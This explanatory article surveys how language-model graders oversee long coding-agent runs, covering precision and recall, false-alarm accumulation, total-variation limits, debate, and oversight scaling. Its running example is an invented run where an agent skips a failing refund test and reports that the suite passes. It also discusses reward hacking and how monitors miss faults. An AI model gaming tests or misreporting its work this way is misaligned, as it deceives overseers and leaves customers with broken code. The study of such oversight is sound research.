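# Using language models to grade long coding-agent runs: how reliable is automated oversight?

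## Coding agents, their transcripts and the models that grade them

A coding agent is a language model (a program trained to continue text) that works on software by repeatedly issuing a command, reading the result and deciding what to do next. Developers use coding agents to fix bugs, add features and run experiments, and a single assignment can take hundreds of commands. Someone has to check the work, but most people don't have time to read the whole record of a run. Companies and researchers therefore use another language model to judge the work from that record. This second model is the grader, which papers also call a judge, a monitor or a verifier.

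### One run, step by step

The programmer Simon Willison describes a coding agent as "LLM + system prompt + tools in a loop". LLM means large language model, the system prompt is a set of standing instructions, and tools are actions such as running a shell command or editing a file. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how the loop works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness, which is ordinary software around the model, puts the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness carries out the action, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a message instead of a tool request. The main product is usually a set of changed files, and the final message is only the agent's own account of them.

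In this invented run, a developer asks the agent to fix a bug in an online shop: "Discounted orders are sometimes a penny out. Fix the rounding and make sure the tests pass."

| Step | What the agent does | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches the code for "discount" | Three files, among them the pricing file |
| 2 | Opens the pricing file | The code rounds the price of each item, then adds the items up |
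| 3 | Runs the project's 42 tests | 41 pass; the test of discounted totals fails |
| 4 | Edits the pricing file to add first and round once | File saved |
| 5 | Runs the tests again | 41 pass; the discount test now passes, but a refund test fails |
| 6 | Opens the refund test | The test requires a full refund to equal the amount charged |
| 7 | Marks the refund test "skip" | File saved |
| 8 | Runs the tests again | 41 pass, 1 skipped |
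| 9 | Sends its final message: "Fixed the rounding of discounted orders. The test suite passes." | The run ends |

The refund code still rounds item by item, so a customer who returns a discounted order may now get back a penny more or less than they paid. The test failure at step 5 was caused by a real problem, but the agent set that test to be skipped at step 7 and didn't mention this in its message. The message is still literally true, because most test tools count a suite with a skipped test as passing.

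The whole sequence of actions and results is the trajectory, and the transcript is the written record of it, which is what a grader reads. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, write a trajectory as

τ = (s₀, r₁, a₁, o₁, r₂, a₂, o₂, …, r_T, a_T, o_T)

where s₀ is the instruction together with the starting state of the files, r is the agent's private reasoning before a command, a is the command and o is the output. In the shop example T is 8, because the final message is not a command, and a₇ is the skip. A transcript need not contain all of this. In the Codex message format that Bolin prints, for instance, the reasoning appears as a short summary plus an encrypted block, so a person or model with only that record has the summary to go on.

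Length matters because a language model can handle only a limited amount of text in one call. It processes text as tokens, whole numbers that each stand for a word or part of one, and its context window is the maximum number of tokens per call, input and output together. Codex sends the history again at each step, so the prompt grows with every command, and Bolin notes that hundreds of tool calls in one turn could exhaust the window. When the prompt passes a set size, Codex compacts it by replacing the full history with a shorter list of items, and the agent continues from that list. The grader also has a context window, so whoever sets it up must decide whether to supply the full transcript, pieces of it or a summary. A summary of the shop run such as "fixed the rounding, dealt with a failing test, reran the suite" would leave out step 7.

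### Tests, people and graders

Tests are the usual first check. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* how SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark built from real software repositories, uses them. Each task comes with some tests that fail before the repair and must pass after it, and others that already pass and must keep passing. Both sets come from the change the project's human developers made. In the shop example, the discount test belongs to the first set and the refund test to the second. The agent's work would fail if a benchmark ran its own copy of both tests, but it would pass if a company ran the test files as the agent left them. Because agents can alter tests in this way, *hacktrace* (2026) treats a passing run as insufficient evidence that the task is complete. Benchmark designers often use held-out tests, which the agent never sees while it works.

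Outcome grading scores only the finished code, usually with tests. Li and colleagues write this as R = V(env_T), where a verifier V runs on the final state of the environment and returns a reward R. The agent's earlier actions affect the reward only through the state they leave behind. Li and colleagues call it reward hacking when an agent gets its reward by subverting the measurement instead of doing the task, and they point out that R alone cannot distinguish reward hacking from doing the task.

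People can read both the transcript and the code. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, describes human judgement as the gold standard, but also as slow and expensive, with uneven coverage and tired reviewers when the material is long. A model grader costs less than an expert and can grade free-form work that no test can score. But the guide notes that a model grader may give different verdicts on the same material, costs more than running code, and needs checking against human graders before anyone can trust it. The guide recommends tests where possible, models where necessary, and people for occasional validation.

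Trajectory grading means scoring how the agent did the work by reading the transcript. Its use is disputed. Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026), whose *AgentLens* benchmark reviews whole sessions with coding assistants, argue that an agent can satisfy a pass-or-fail check while skipping required validation or misreporting the final state, and that the transcript keeps the evidence. Anthropic warns that requiring a particular sequence of tool calls penalizes agents for valid routes that evaluators didn't foresee, so it is often better to grade what the agent produced than the path it took. But in the same guide, Anthropic suggests adding a model's reading of the transcript to the tests on coding tasks, so the objection applies much more to rigid checklists of steps than to reading the transcript.

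Either approach could work for the shop run, because a reviewer who compares the changed files with the originals will find the skip marker. But suppose the agent had left the refund test alone, never run the suite after its edit, and still reported that everything passed. The changed files don't record which commands the agent ran. Rerunning the tests would show that the report was wrong, but only the transcript would show that the agent hadn't run the tests after its edit.

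### What a grader receives and returns

At its simplest, a grader is a prompt template. *AJ-Bench* (2026) includes one for tasks in graphical interfaces. It has blanks for the instruction and the trajectory, followed by a few fixed guidelines, such as to act as an impartial judge and to look for errors and inconsistencies. The model must write an analysis and then a single verdict, TRUE if the agent completed the task and FALSE if it did not.

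Other designs give the grader much more. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), three models (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7) each receive the task, the trajectory, the submitted code, a reference solution and the benchmark's results. Using the same codebook, each model independently returns all applicable category labels, a short reason for each label and a flag for uncertainty. They are instructed to distinguish tests that the agent planned from checks that it actually ran. A grader can also work from selected evidence. For the checks on cheating in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), an automatic search first looks for suspicious patterns such as download commands. Claude Sonnet 5 then receives the task prompt, a list of the submitted files and the search results, so it may never see evidence that the search missed. It returns a verdict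 on whether the agent attempted a hack, with a brief explanation.

Many graders follow a rubric, a written list of criteria. *MyPCBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a desktop computer, gives each task 3 to 13 criteria. The grader (a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) goes through the full trajectory once per criterion and returns s = 1 for success or s = 0 for failure. Each criterion has a weight w, the weights within a task add up to one, and the score is the sum of w × s. A rubric for the shop bug might give 0.5 for correct discounted totals, 0.3 for keeping every existing test running and passing, and 0.2 for an accurate final message. The agent meets only the first criterion, so it scores 0.5.

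A developer cannot tell from a score of 0.5 alone which half is missing, so Podivilov and colleagues ask for a written review with each score. Their graders rate the end result, compliance with instructions, behavioural pitfalls, tool use and how pleasant the session was for the user. Each review ends with a few lines that name an aspect, its severity and the evidence in the transcript.

### Detecting a fault, locating it and rating it

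Detection means judging whether a run contains a fault, location means identifying the step or steps responsible, and severity is how much the fault matters. A grader can detect a fault without being able to locate it. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), a set of agent records in which human annotators marked the errors, separates these three in its data. Each error has a category, a location, a quotation as evidence, a description and an impact of low, medium or high.

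In the shop run, a grader might raise a flag because it wrongly treats the new rounding at step 4 as a bug. That grader would be right on detection but wrong on location, and a developer who followed its advice would undo the good part of the work. Annotators may also disagree about the right location, since one might mark only the skip at step 7 and another might add the message at step 9. Severity is even harder to settle. Only a penny is at stake, but a shop whose refunds do not match its charges may have an accounting problem, and a reviewer may reasonably care more about the disabled test than about the penny.

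Li and colleagues test whether the grader can locate offending commands by numbering every command in the transcript and having the grader return the numbers of the offending ones. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which covers agents that operate a computer through its screen, requires a judgement at every step: which subgoal the agent is pursuing, whether that subgoal is feasible at that point, and whether the step advances or completes it.

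### What people use the grades for

Some grades are used to compare models. Podivilov and colleagues use theirs to rank agents, and they also run the benchmark nightly on their own product to catch versions that have got worse. A grader that is equally harsh on every model has little effect on a ranking, but one that favours a particular model's writing style can change the order.

Developers also use grades to train models. In reinforcement learning, they adjust a model so that behaviour which earned a high reward becomes more likely. Li and colleagues note that the verifiers that score research agents also provide the reward signals for training them, so a hack that gets past the verifier corrupts the training. Grades can also be used to select training examples. In one baseline of *Quality, Not Just Outcome* (2026), GPT-4o reads the bug description and the agent's reasoning and tool calls,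 but not the reference repair or the results of the held-out tests. It scores each run from 1 to 5 on four dimensions, including planning and whether the agent's claims rest on what it had observed. The 1,024 eligible runs with the highest average scores are then used for training. With either method, the model learns the bad behaviour that the grader missed. If the shop run got full marks, training on it would make skipped tests more common. *hacktrace* adds that using a monitor as a training signal creates a feedback loop, because training changes the behaviour that the monitor has to detect.

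The remaining use is monitoring agents as they work. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents with a system that sorts alerts by severity, and that staff review the moderate ones. A monitor meant to intervene during a run has less information than one that reads the transcript afterwards. *Counsel* (2026) reproduces this limit by giving the grader, at each step, only the information the agent had and the agent's output at that step. At step 7 of the shop run, such a grader's input would show the skip, but not whether the agent was going to restore the test later or mention the skip in the final message.

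### Scalable oversight

Researchers named the general difficulty before coding agents existed. *Concrete problems in AI safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) listed among the field's practical problems an objective that takes too many resources to evaluate frequently. It called this problem "scalable supervision", though "scalable oversight" is now the usual name. Its running example was a cleaning robot. The robot's owner could spend hours inspecting the office after one attempt, but nobody can do that for every attempt in training. Training therefore has to rely on signals that are easier to check, such as visible dirt, which do not perfectly track what the owner wants.

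Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, credit that paper but define the problem differently, as supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task requires. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares the two definitions. The supervisor lacks time in the earlier definition and skill in the later one. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists both as sources of the problem, because frequent human evaluation costs too much and some behaviour is too complex for people to evaluate well. Any working programmer who looked at the skipped refund test would recognise the fault within seconds, so the only problem there is that nobody looks. But a reviewer with a whole week may still miss a subtle error in a long piece of numerical code.

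Bowman and colleagues also describe a way to study the second difficulty before systems surpass experts, called sandwiching and based on a proposal by Ajeya Cotra. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, using the oversight method being tested, such as debate between models. The experts join only at the end, to judge how well the participants did.

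Tests of graders generally compare the grader's verdict with a reference label, which is a verdict the researchers trust more. The label may come from people who read the transcript, from a fault the researchers planted, or from replaying the run to find out what happened.

### Measuring a grader

Suppose a grader reads 200 runs, and the reference labels mark 40 of them as faulty.

| | Grader flags the run | Grader passes the run | Total |
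|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty run | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Sound run | 16 | 144 | 160 |
| Total | 46 | 154 | 200 |

- **Recall** is the share of real faults that the grader flags: 30 of 40, or 75%.
- **Precision** is the share of its flags that are real faults: 30 of 46, or about 65%.
- **False-alarm rate** is the share of sound work that it flags: 16 of 160, or 10%.
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which comes to about 0.70 here.

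A grader can reach perfect recall by flagging everything, so recall means little without one of the other figures. Precision depends on how common faults are. If the same grader, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, grades 10,000 runs of which only 100 are faulty, it flags 75 of the faulty runs and 990 of the 9,900 sound ones. Its precision drops to about 7% and its F1 to about 0.13. Precision measured on a test set where a fifth of the runs are faulty is therefore a poor guide to precision in a workplace where one in a hundred is.

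The same measures apply to locating bad commands, but they count commands instead of runs. If the reference label for the shop run marks only step 7 and the grader returns steps 4 and 7, its recall is 100%, its precision is 50% and its F1 is about 0.67. Li and colleagues compute the three figures for each run and then average them, so a run with hundreds of bad commands counts no more than a run with one.

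Many graders return a suspicion score instead of a yes or no, so someone has to choose the threshold above which a run is flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and false alarms. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures a grader's performance without requiring a threshold. It is the probability that the grader gives a randomly chosen faulty run a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ordering. If two faulty runs score 80 and 40 and three sound runs score 60, 20 and 10, the faulty run scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

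AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score in that example leaves AUROC at 0.83, even though a run that scored 80 now scores 40. Calibration measures how closely the scores match the reference values. If the scores are meant as percentage chances of a fault, about 80% of the runs that score 80 should be faulty. Good ordering is enough for a team that only wants to read the most suspicious runs first, but a team that blocks every run above a fixed score, or uses the score as a training reward, also needs good calibration.

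## Why long action sequences should be hard to grade

The shop run had only eight commands, and anyone who read them all would find the skipped test. We can expect graders to do worse on runs of hundreds of commands, for several reasons. These reasons rest on different premises, so a grader may have one problem without the others. Some of the problems would also apply to a run of ten commands.

### False alarms accumulate

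Suppose a grader judges each step separately, and a run counts as faulty if the grader flags any step. Let f be the probability that the grader wrongly flags a sound step. If its errors are independent, the grader passes every step of a sound n-step run with probability (1 − f)^n. The false-alarm rate for whole runs is therefore 1 − (1 − f)^n.

| Steps in the run | f = 0.01% | f = 0.1% | f = 1% |
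|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 264 | 2.6% | 23% | 93% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |

To keep the rate at 5% over 264 steps, f would have to be about 0.02%, or one error in roughly 5,000 sound steps.

Independence means that a false flag on one step doesn't make a false flag on another more likely. Coding transcripts probably violate this. A grader that misunderstands an unusual build system may flag every command that touches it, so false flags cluster in a few runs and the other runs have none. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) tested a small classifier that scores each call an agent makes to its model, with the threshold set to flag 5% of harmless calls. Under independence, about 69% of harmless episodes would have had at least one flag. Clustering reduced the actual share to 59%, which is still most of them. With no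 assumption about dependence, the false-flag rate for whole runs can be anywhere between f and n × f. For 264 steps and f = 0.1%, that range is 0.1% to 26%, so the formula's 23% is close to the worst case.

The value of f also varies widely between models. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, had eight models check physics solutions one numbered step at a time, and counted a solution as flagged if any step was flagged. The share of sound solutions that were not flagged ranged from 18% to 97% across the models.

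A grader that reads the whole transcript once and gives one verdict has no per-step error to accumulate, so the formula doesn't apply to it directly. It might still flag long runs more often because they contain more odd-looking moments. Measuring the false-alarm rate on whole sound runs of different lengths would show whether it does. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the quantity to measure as the probability that a monitor raises an alarm at any step, given that the sequence is safe. For a step-by-step grader, one could compare the measured curve with the curve calculated from its f. The measurement has to be repeated for each agent. When *CURA* (2026), a study of alarms for computer-use agents, applied a fixed threshold to runs planned by a frontier model, the false-alarm rate tripled.

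### Few flags are right when faults are rare

Precision falls when faults are rare, as the earlier example with 1% faulty runs showed. If 2% of 10,000 runs are bad, a grader with 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate flags 160 bad runs and 490 sound ones, so about one flag in four is right. Writing π for the share of bad runs, r for recall and a for the false-alarm rate on whole runs,

precision = πr ÷ (πr + (1 − π)a)

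Better recall hardly helps, since a grader that caught all 200 bad runs would still have a precision of only 29%. With recall unchanged, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.6% for half the flags to be right, and to about 0.2% for nine in ten. If errors accumulated and raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to the 23% in the table above, the grader would flag about 2,275 sound runs and its precision would drop below 7%.

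How much this matters depends on how the flags are used. A team can find 80% of the bad runs by reading all 650 flagged runs, which are 6.5% of the total. Of the 9,350 runs the grader passed, only 40 (0.4%) are bad. But if a system automatically blocked every flagged run, three out of four blocked runs would be good ones.

The argument assumes that faults are rare, which is more true of some faults than others. Coding agents often fail at their tasks, and if a third of runs were bad, 89% of the same grader's flags would be correct. The argument is strongest for uncommon and serious misconduct, such as disabling a check and concealing it.

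*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) reports measurements from four combinations of dataset and monitor, in which between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms fell on safe runs. These shares depend on the proportion of unsafe runs in each dataset, so they would be higher for the same monitors in a workplace where a smaller proportion of runs are unsafe. To find the real share of bad runs in a workplace, someone has to check a random sample that includes runs the grader passed, which takes a lot of work. In the example above, a sample of 500 passed runs would contain about two bad ones.

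### Some faults belong to no single step

Programmers often skip a failing test temporarily while they investigate something else. Skipping the test at step 7 of the shop run was a fault only because the agent never restored it and did not mention the skip in its final message. That message also looks normal on its own. A grader that sees one step at a time cannot tell this skip from a harmless one, so it must flag both or pass both. Research code has a similar problem. An agent may run forty sound experiments and report only the best result as if it were the only one, even though no single command in that run is wrong.

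*When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (2026) derives a limit for any system that flags a run when it flags at least one step. The share of bad runs the system catches cannot exceed the sum of its per-step false-alarm rates plus the sum of how much each step, seen alone, differs between good and bad runs. If each step, seen alone, looks the same in both, the second sum is zero, and the system can catch more bad runs only by raising more false alarms.

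Giving the grader the whole transcript removes this limit, but the grader then has to connect two passages that may lie hundreds of commands apart. It is unclear how often that is necessary, since a deleted test or a hard-coded answer is visible in one command. A good test would be to label each fault with the smallest set of steps that reveals it, then show the same grader the step alone, the step with everything before it, and the full run. The physics study is not a clean test of this, as Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge, because their step-by-step condition simultaneously hides later steps, splits up the solution and adds a decision at each step. Their pilot suggests that the labels will be hard to get. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step.

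### The transcript may not contain the deciding fact

If the evidence is in the transcript, a grader with unlimited patience and skill would overcome every difficulty described so far except the rarity of faults. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) works out what happens when some or all of that evidence is missing.

Let P₀ and P₁ be the probability distributions of transcripts from sound and faulty runs, respectively. The total-variation distance TV(P₀, P₁) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P₀ and P₁ give to the same set of transcripts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same transcript. Xu scores monitors by balanced accuracy, the average of recall (the share of faulty runs that the monitor flags) and the share of sound runs that it passes. Random guessing scores 50%.

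The proof is short. Any grader that returns pass or fail, however capable, amounts to a set A of transcripts that it passes. It passes a sound run with probability P₀(A) and catches a faulty one with probability 1 − P₁(A), so

balanced accuracy = ½[P₀(A) + 1 − P₁(A)] = ½ + ½[P₀(A) − P₁(A)] ≤ ½ + ½ TV(P₀, P₁)

Suppose sound and faulty runs differ visibly only in how often the agent reran the tests after its last edit, which it did in 70% of sound runs and 40% of faulty ones. The total variation distance (TV) is then 0.3, and no grader can score above 65%. If TV is 0, every grader performs at chance, even with a stronger model or more reasoning.

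Xu tests the bound on a service with many customers. A customer asks for an item from their own record, the assistant states a value, and the monitor must decide whether the value leaked from another customer's record. When both customers' values come from the same pool and a coin flip decides whose is whose, TV is exactly 0, so no monitor can beat chance, and all nine models tested were at chance. When the leaked value is of the wrong kind, such as a blood group in place of an address, TV is 1 and a 20-line program scores 100%, but the models averaged 60.9%. Adding a sentence to the prompt that told the models to check whether the value was of the right kind raised the average for seven of them from 58.9% to 83.8%. Much of the failure therefore came from not using the available evidence. The models, which ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, were no longer the strongest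 available by September 2026, and newer ones may need less prompting.

Xu proposes that the operator repeat the request after changing the other customer's data. If the answer changes, it depended on data it should not have used.

| What the monitor has | Without a comparison rule | With a comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| One transcript | 50.5% | 50.4% (the monitor imagines the second run) |
| A second run, actually executed | 65.8% | 90.0% |
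| The customer's true stored value (six models) | 68.2% | 100% |

Imagining the second run was useless because the models usually just repeated the value they had already seen.

The paper also varies the length of the session, from 2 to 64 turns. Monitors with a single transcript scored between 49.6% and 50.3% at every length, but Xu built the sessions so that TV was always 0, and no other outcome was possible. The result therefore shows neither that length is harmless nor that graders fail on long transcripts. Length could affect scores only under the remedy, where two of the seven models, Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B, lost up to 39 points between 2 and 64 turns. The other five stayed level or improved by up to 9, and nothing in the short sessions predicted which models would decline.

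Coding transcripts don't fit the extreme case well. Xu's leak is by definition a difference between two runs, whereas a grader can see the skipped refund test in a single run. The long sessions were also synthetic and involved no real agent. Still, coding transcripts do lack some facts that would decide the grade, such as the contents of a file the agent never opened, how a library behaves on the production server, or what the customer wanted but didn't write down. A harness may also have cut a long output or withheld the agent's reasoning. On this argument, the danger comes from what the grader is not shown, because adding more of the same run can never lower TV and a summary can never raise it.

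Rerunning a coding agent is also harder than repeating a request for an address, because two sound runs on the same task will differ in many commands. Xu ran into a small version of this problem. Monitors that compared only the requested value caught 99.7% of leaks in that value but 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the response. Monitors that compared everything caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but flagged 75.7% of clean responses. Rerunning only the tests, or the exact commands in the transcript, takes less compute and gives results that vary less.

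Nobody can compute TV for real coding runs, but a grader's score gives a lower bound. Balanced accuracy of 80% on a large sample implies that TV is at least about 0.6. To check whether the transcript is missing evidence, researchers can give the same grader the transcript alone, then the transcript with the final files or a replay. A large improvement suggests that the transcript was missing evidence. A lack of improvement is harder to interpret, because Xu's models often contained the answer but didn't use it.

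### The grader may share the agent's weaknesses

An agent may introduce a bug because it misunderstands a library. A grader with similar training may misunderstand it in the same way and approve the code, and a weaker grader may not follow the code at all. Much of a coding transcript is still easier to check than to produce, because noticing a skipped test takes far less skill than fixing a rounding bug. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts from the common argument that checking is easier than doing, and gives the example of a robot's backflip that a person can judge but could not perform. The argument is much less clear for a subtle error in numerical code, where a reviewer may have to redo the derivation.

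A second grader helps less the more its mistakes overlap with the first's. If each grader misses 20% of faults and their misses are independent, 4% of faults get past both. That share rises to 12% if the correlation between their misses is 0.5, and to 20% if it is 1. In general, the share is p² + ρp(1 − p), where p is each grader's miss rate and ρ is the correlation.

Xu encountered this problem by accident. Two frontier models had reviewed an earlier version of the benchmark and approved all 40 of its domains as impossible to solve from one transcript. A simple statistical test then showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a monitor could beat chance without understanding anything. Correcting this flaw, which both reviewers had missed, overturned three of the paper's findings. This is only one case, but it shows that agreement between two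 models can be weak evidence.

Graders may also rely on the result when they cannot follow the work. Yeadon and colleagues tested monitors ranging from Qwen3-32B to Claude Fable 5 on 237 solutions to 79 hard physics questions. Telling the monitors the correct answer raised balanced accuracy from 0.637 to 0.796. Recall rose by 0.299 on solutions with a wrong answer, but it did not improve on the 24 solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. When the researchers instead told the monitors that each wrong answer was correct, the share of wrong-answer solutions flagged was 0.659 lower than when the monitors had the true answer. A line reading "all tests passed" might have the same effect on someone grading a coding transcript, though the study covered no code.

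To test this argument, researchers would give the same faults to graders that are weaker than the agent, equal to it and stronger, and record which faults each grader misses. They would then compare the overlap in missed faults with the overlap expected if the misses were independent. Planted faults suit this test well because the researchers know what there was to find.

### Debate

Debate is a proposal for getting reliable verdicts from a judge who cannot check the whole work. In Irving and colleagues' version, two models answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, models trained to win should learn to be honest.

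The debate can be short because the debaters follow only the point in dispute. Suppose Alice describes the state of a project after steps 132 and 264 of a 264-step run, and Bob thinks the final description is false. Bob says which half contains the first false claim, Alice describes the midpoint of that half, and they repeat the process. After at most nine halvings they disagree about one command, and the judge checks only that. In theory, with debaters of unlimited ability and a judge limited to quick calculations, debate can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which covers problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory and any amount of time. A judge who checks a single model's answer directly can settle only the smaller class NP (assuming, as most computer scientists do, that the two classes differ). Irving and colleagues call this result an analogy and don't expect real systems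 to match it. In their own small experiment, the judge had to identify handwritten digits from six pixels of each image. Its accuracy was 59.4% when the pixels were random and 88.9% when an honest and a dishonest debater chose them.

Several assumptions behind debate hold fairly well for a coding transcript. Debaters must be able to present evidence that cannot be faked, and a quotation from the transcript is easy to check if the harness wrote the record. Faults that span several steps are also less of a problem, because Bob can show step 7 of the shop run next to its final message.

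Other assumptions of debate hold less well. The debaters should be about equally strong, which is easy to arrange with two copies of one model, but neither copy will raise a bug that both miss. Debate also cannot supply a fact that neither debater can reveal. The halving argument also requires deterministic steps. Irving and colleagues point out that with random steps, a dishonest debater could choose outcomes that are individually plausible but wildly improbable together. Because a transcript records what happened, the judge can still check that a command gave the recorded output, but can't tell from the transcript whether a test that passed once would pass again.

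*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addresses two of these limits. Its protocols cover systems with randomness, and the honest debater needs far less computation than in the original debate protocol, which could require it to simulate an exponential number of steps. However, the debaters must write out a complete argument that a human could check. For code, that would mean documentation detailed enough to answer every plausible criticism in advance.

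The harder problem is the obfuscated argument, in which a debater splits an easy question into pieces so hard that nobody can find the false one. For example, a fast test can show that the product of two large primes isn't prime. A dishonest debater can still claim that it is, divide the possible factors into ranges and assert that each range contains none. Both debaters know that one assertion is false, but to find it they would have to factor the number. Similarly, a reviewer may be sure that a large change to a codebase has broken something but be unable to say where.

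*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the critic doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only gives each one a probability of being true. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. If she is right, she earns a reward proportional to his error. A human judges the last claim. If one of q subclaims is false and neither player knows which, Bob gives each a 1/q chance of being false. Alice then can't identify an estimate that is far off to challenge. For a pull request, a proposed set of code changes, she would have to supply enough reliable tests that the code probably works even if Bob doubts each test a little.

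The guarantee that an honest Alice can win holds only for stable claims, where small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims do not have a large effect on the conclusion. The July 2026 revision corrects an error in the original definition of stability. Under the corrected definition, if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, so a smaller ρ means a more stable claim. The paper's example is a majority verdict over many drug trials, for which ρ is 4 when two-thirds of the trials are favourable.

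A transcript checked step by step is much less stable. It divides naturally into halves, and the whole is correct only if both halves are. If each half is wrong with probability ε and errors never fall in both at once, the whole is wrong with probability 2ε, so ρ is 2. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that training needs on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful signal, where d is the number of rounds. With repeated halving of T steps, 2^d is about T, so the method needs about as many debates as the transcript has steps and saves little work over checking every step. The method would do better on a claim supported by many overlapping tests, where one faulty test changes little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving claims that depend on exact logic to machine-checked proofs. The method's guarantees also apply to average performance, so they don't ensure a correct verdict on any particular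 run.

Even a sound protocol would be only part of an argument that an agent is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) considers an agent that does AI research inside a company and lists four claims that such an argument needs: the agent has become good at debate, being good at debate makes it mostly honest, it stays honest in use, and the setting where it is used can tolerate some errors. The last claim is plausible for routine bug fixes but much less so for code where one error can do serious damage.

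### Task decomposition

Another approach is to break the grading into smaller questions. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes "factored cognition", in which a person divides a difficult task into subtasks that each take a manageable time. Amplification automates this. Irving and colleagues describe a process in which a person splits a question into subquestions, a model answers them, and the person combines the answers. The model then trains on the result, and further models learn to split questions and combine answers.

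For the shop run, the subquestions might be whether the agent changed any test, whether it ran the suite after its last edit, and whether the final message mentions everything a developer needs to know. These are much easier to answer than "was this a good run?" A rubric is a simple version of the same idea. But someone has to think of the right questions. If nobody asks how the skipped test relates to the final message, the verdict may be wrong even if the answers about each are correct. Debate has an advantage because the opponent has an incentive to find questions that expose problems.

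Errors in the answers also accumulate. If the verdict needs twenty correct answers and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, it gets all twenty right only 82% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. A test would compare direct grading with decomposed grading on the same runs, and record whether each failure came from a missing question, a wrong answer or a mistake in combining the answers.

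### Oversight as a contest between unequal models

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, ask how the chance of successful oversight changes with the abilities of both sides. They treat oversight as a game and give each model two ratings per game, one as overseer and one as the model being overseen. The ratings use the Elo system from chess. If the overseer has rating E_G and its opponent E_H, the overseer wins with probability

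p = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

A player has a 50% chance of beating an equally rated opponent and about a 9% chance of beating one rated 400 points higher. The paper then relates each game rating to a model's general ability. The rating is flat while the model is too weak to play, rises in a straight line once it can, and flattens again when it plays as well as the game allows. Oversight depends on which side's rating rises faster. In the paper's debate game, only the judges improved with general ability. In its code game, where one model hides a fault in a short program and another audits the program, the hiding side gained more. The stronger models were more likely to produce a fault that worked, but they were no better at concealing a working fault.

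The paper also models oversight in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a still stronger one. Every stage must succeed, so the overall probability of success is the product of the stages' probabilities. With the best number of stages and a 400-point gap in general ability, the estimated success rates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for the code game and 9.4% for a simulated escape from a laboratory. The debate figure is only slightly above the 50% a judge would get by guessing.

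These numbers are not reliable forecasts for grading coding agents. The games are simple, and the researchers told the overseen models to deceive, whereas many faults in ordinary coding runs are honest mistakes. Multiplying the stages' success rates also assumes that the stages are independent. Three stages that each succeed 80% of the time would then all succeed 51% of the time, but the true figure could be anywhere from 40% to 80%, depending on how often they fail together. Most importantly for long runs, the model has no term for length, so it predicts the same success whether a grader reads ten commands or five hundred. One could account for length by rating the same graders and agents separately on short and long transcripts and checking whether the gap between their ratings changes.

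## What tests of the finished code miss

Tests of the finished code avoid most of the difficulties of grading a long transcript. A test suite takes the same time to run whether the agent needed ten commands or a thousand, and it usually gives the same result each time. If tests were good enough, nobody would have to read transcripts. Researchers have checked how good they are by adding hidden tests, asking the software's maintainers, and auditing the tests themselves.

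### Visible tests and held-out tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, May 2026) measures how far an agent's results on tests it can see overstate the quality of its code. In each of the benchmark's 30 tasks, the agent builds a complete program from a written specification. The reference versions range from about 1,500 lines for a parser for JSON (a common data format) to about 110,000 lines for an operating-system kernel.

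The agent receives the specification, some starter code and a set of visible tests, which it runs as it works. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the held-out tests combine them. In the database task, for example, visible tests cover joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups separately, while a held-out test may need one query that does all three. The specification warns that the program will have to handle combined use. A reference program passes both sets, so the tasks are possible. The measure is

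Δ = s_val − s_test

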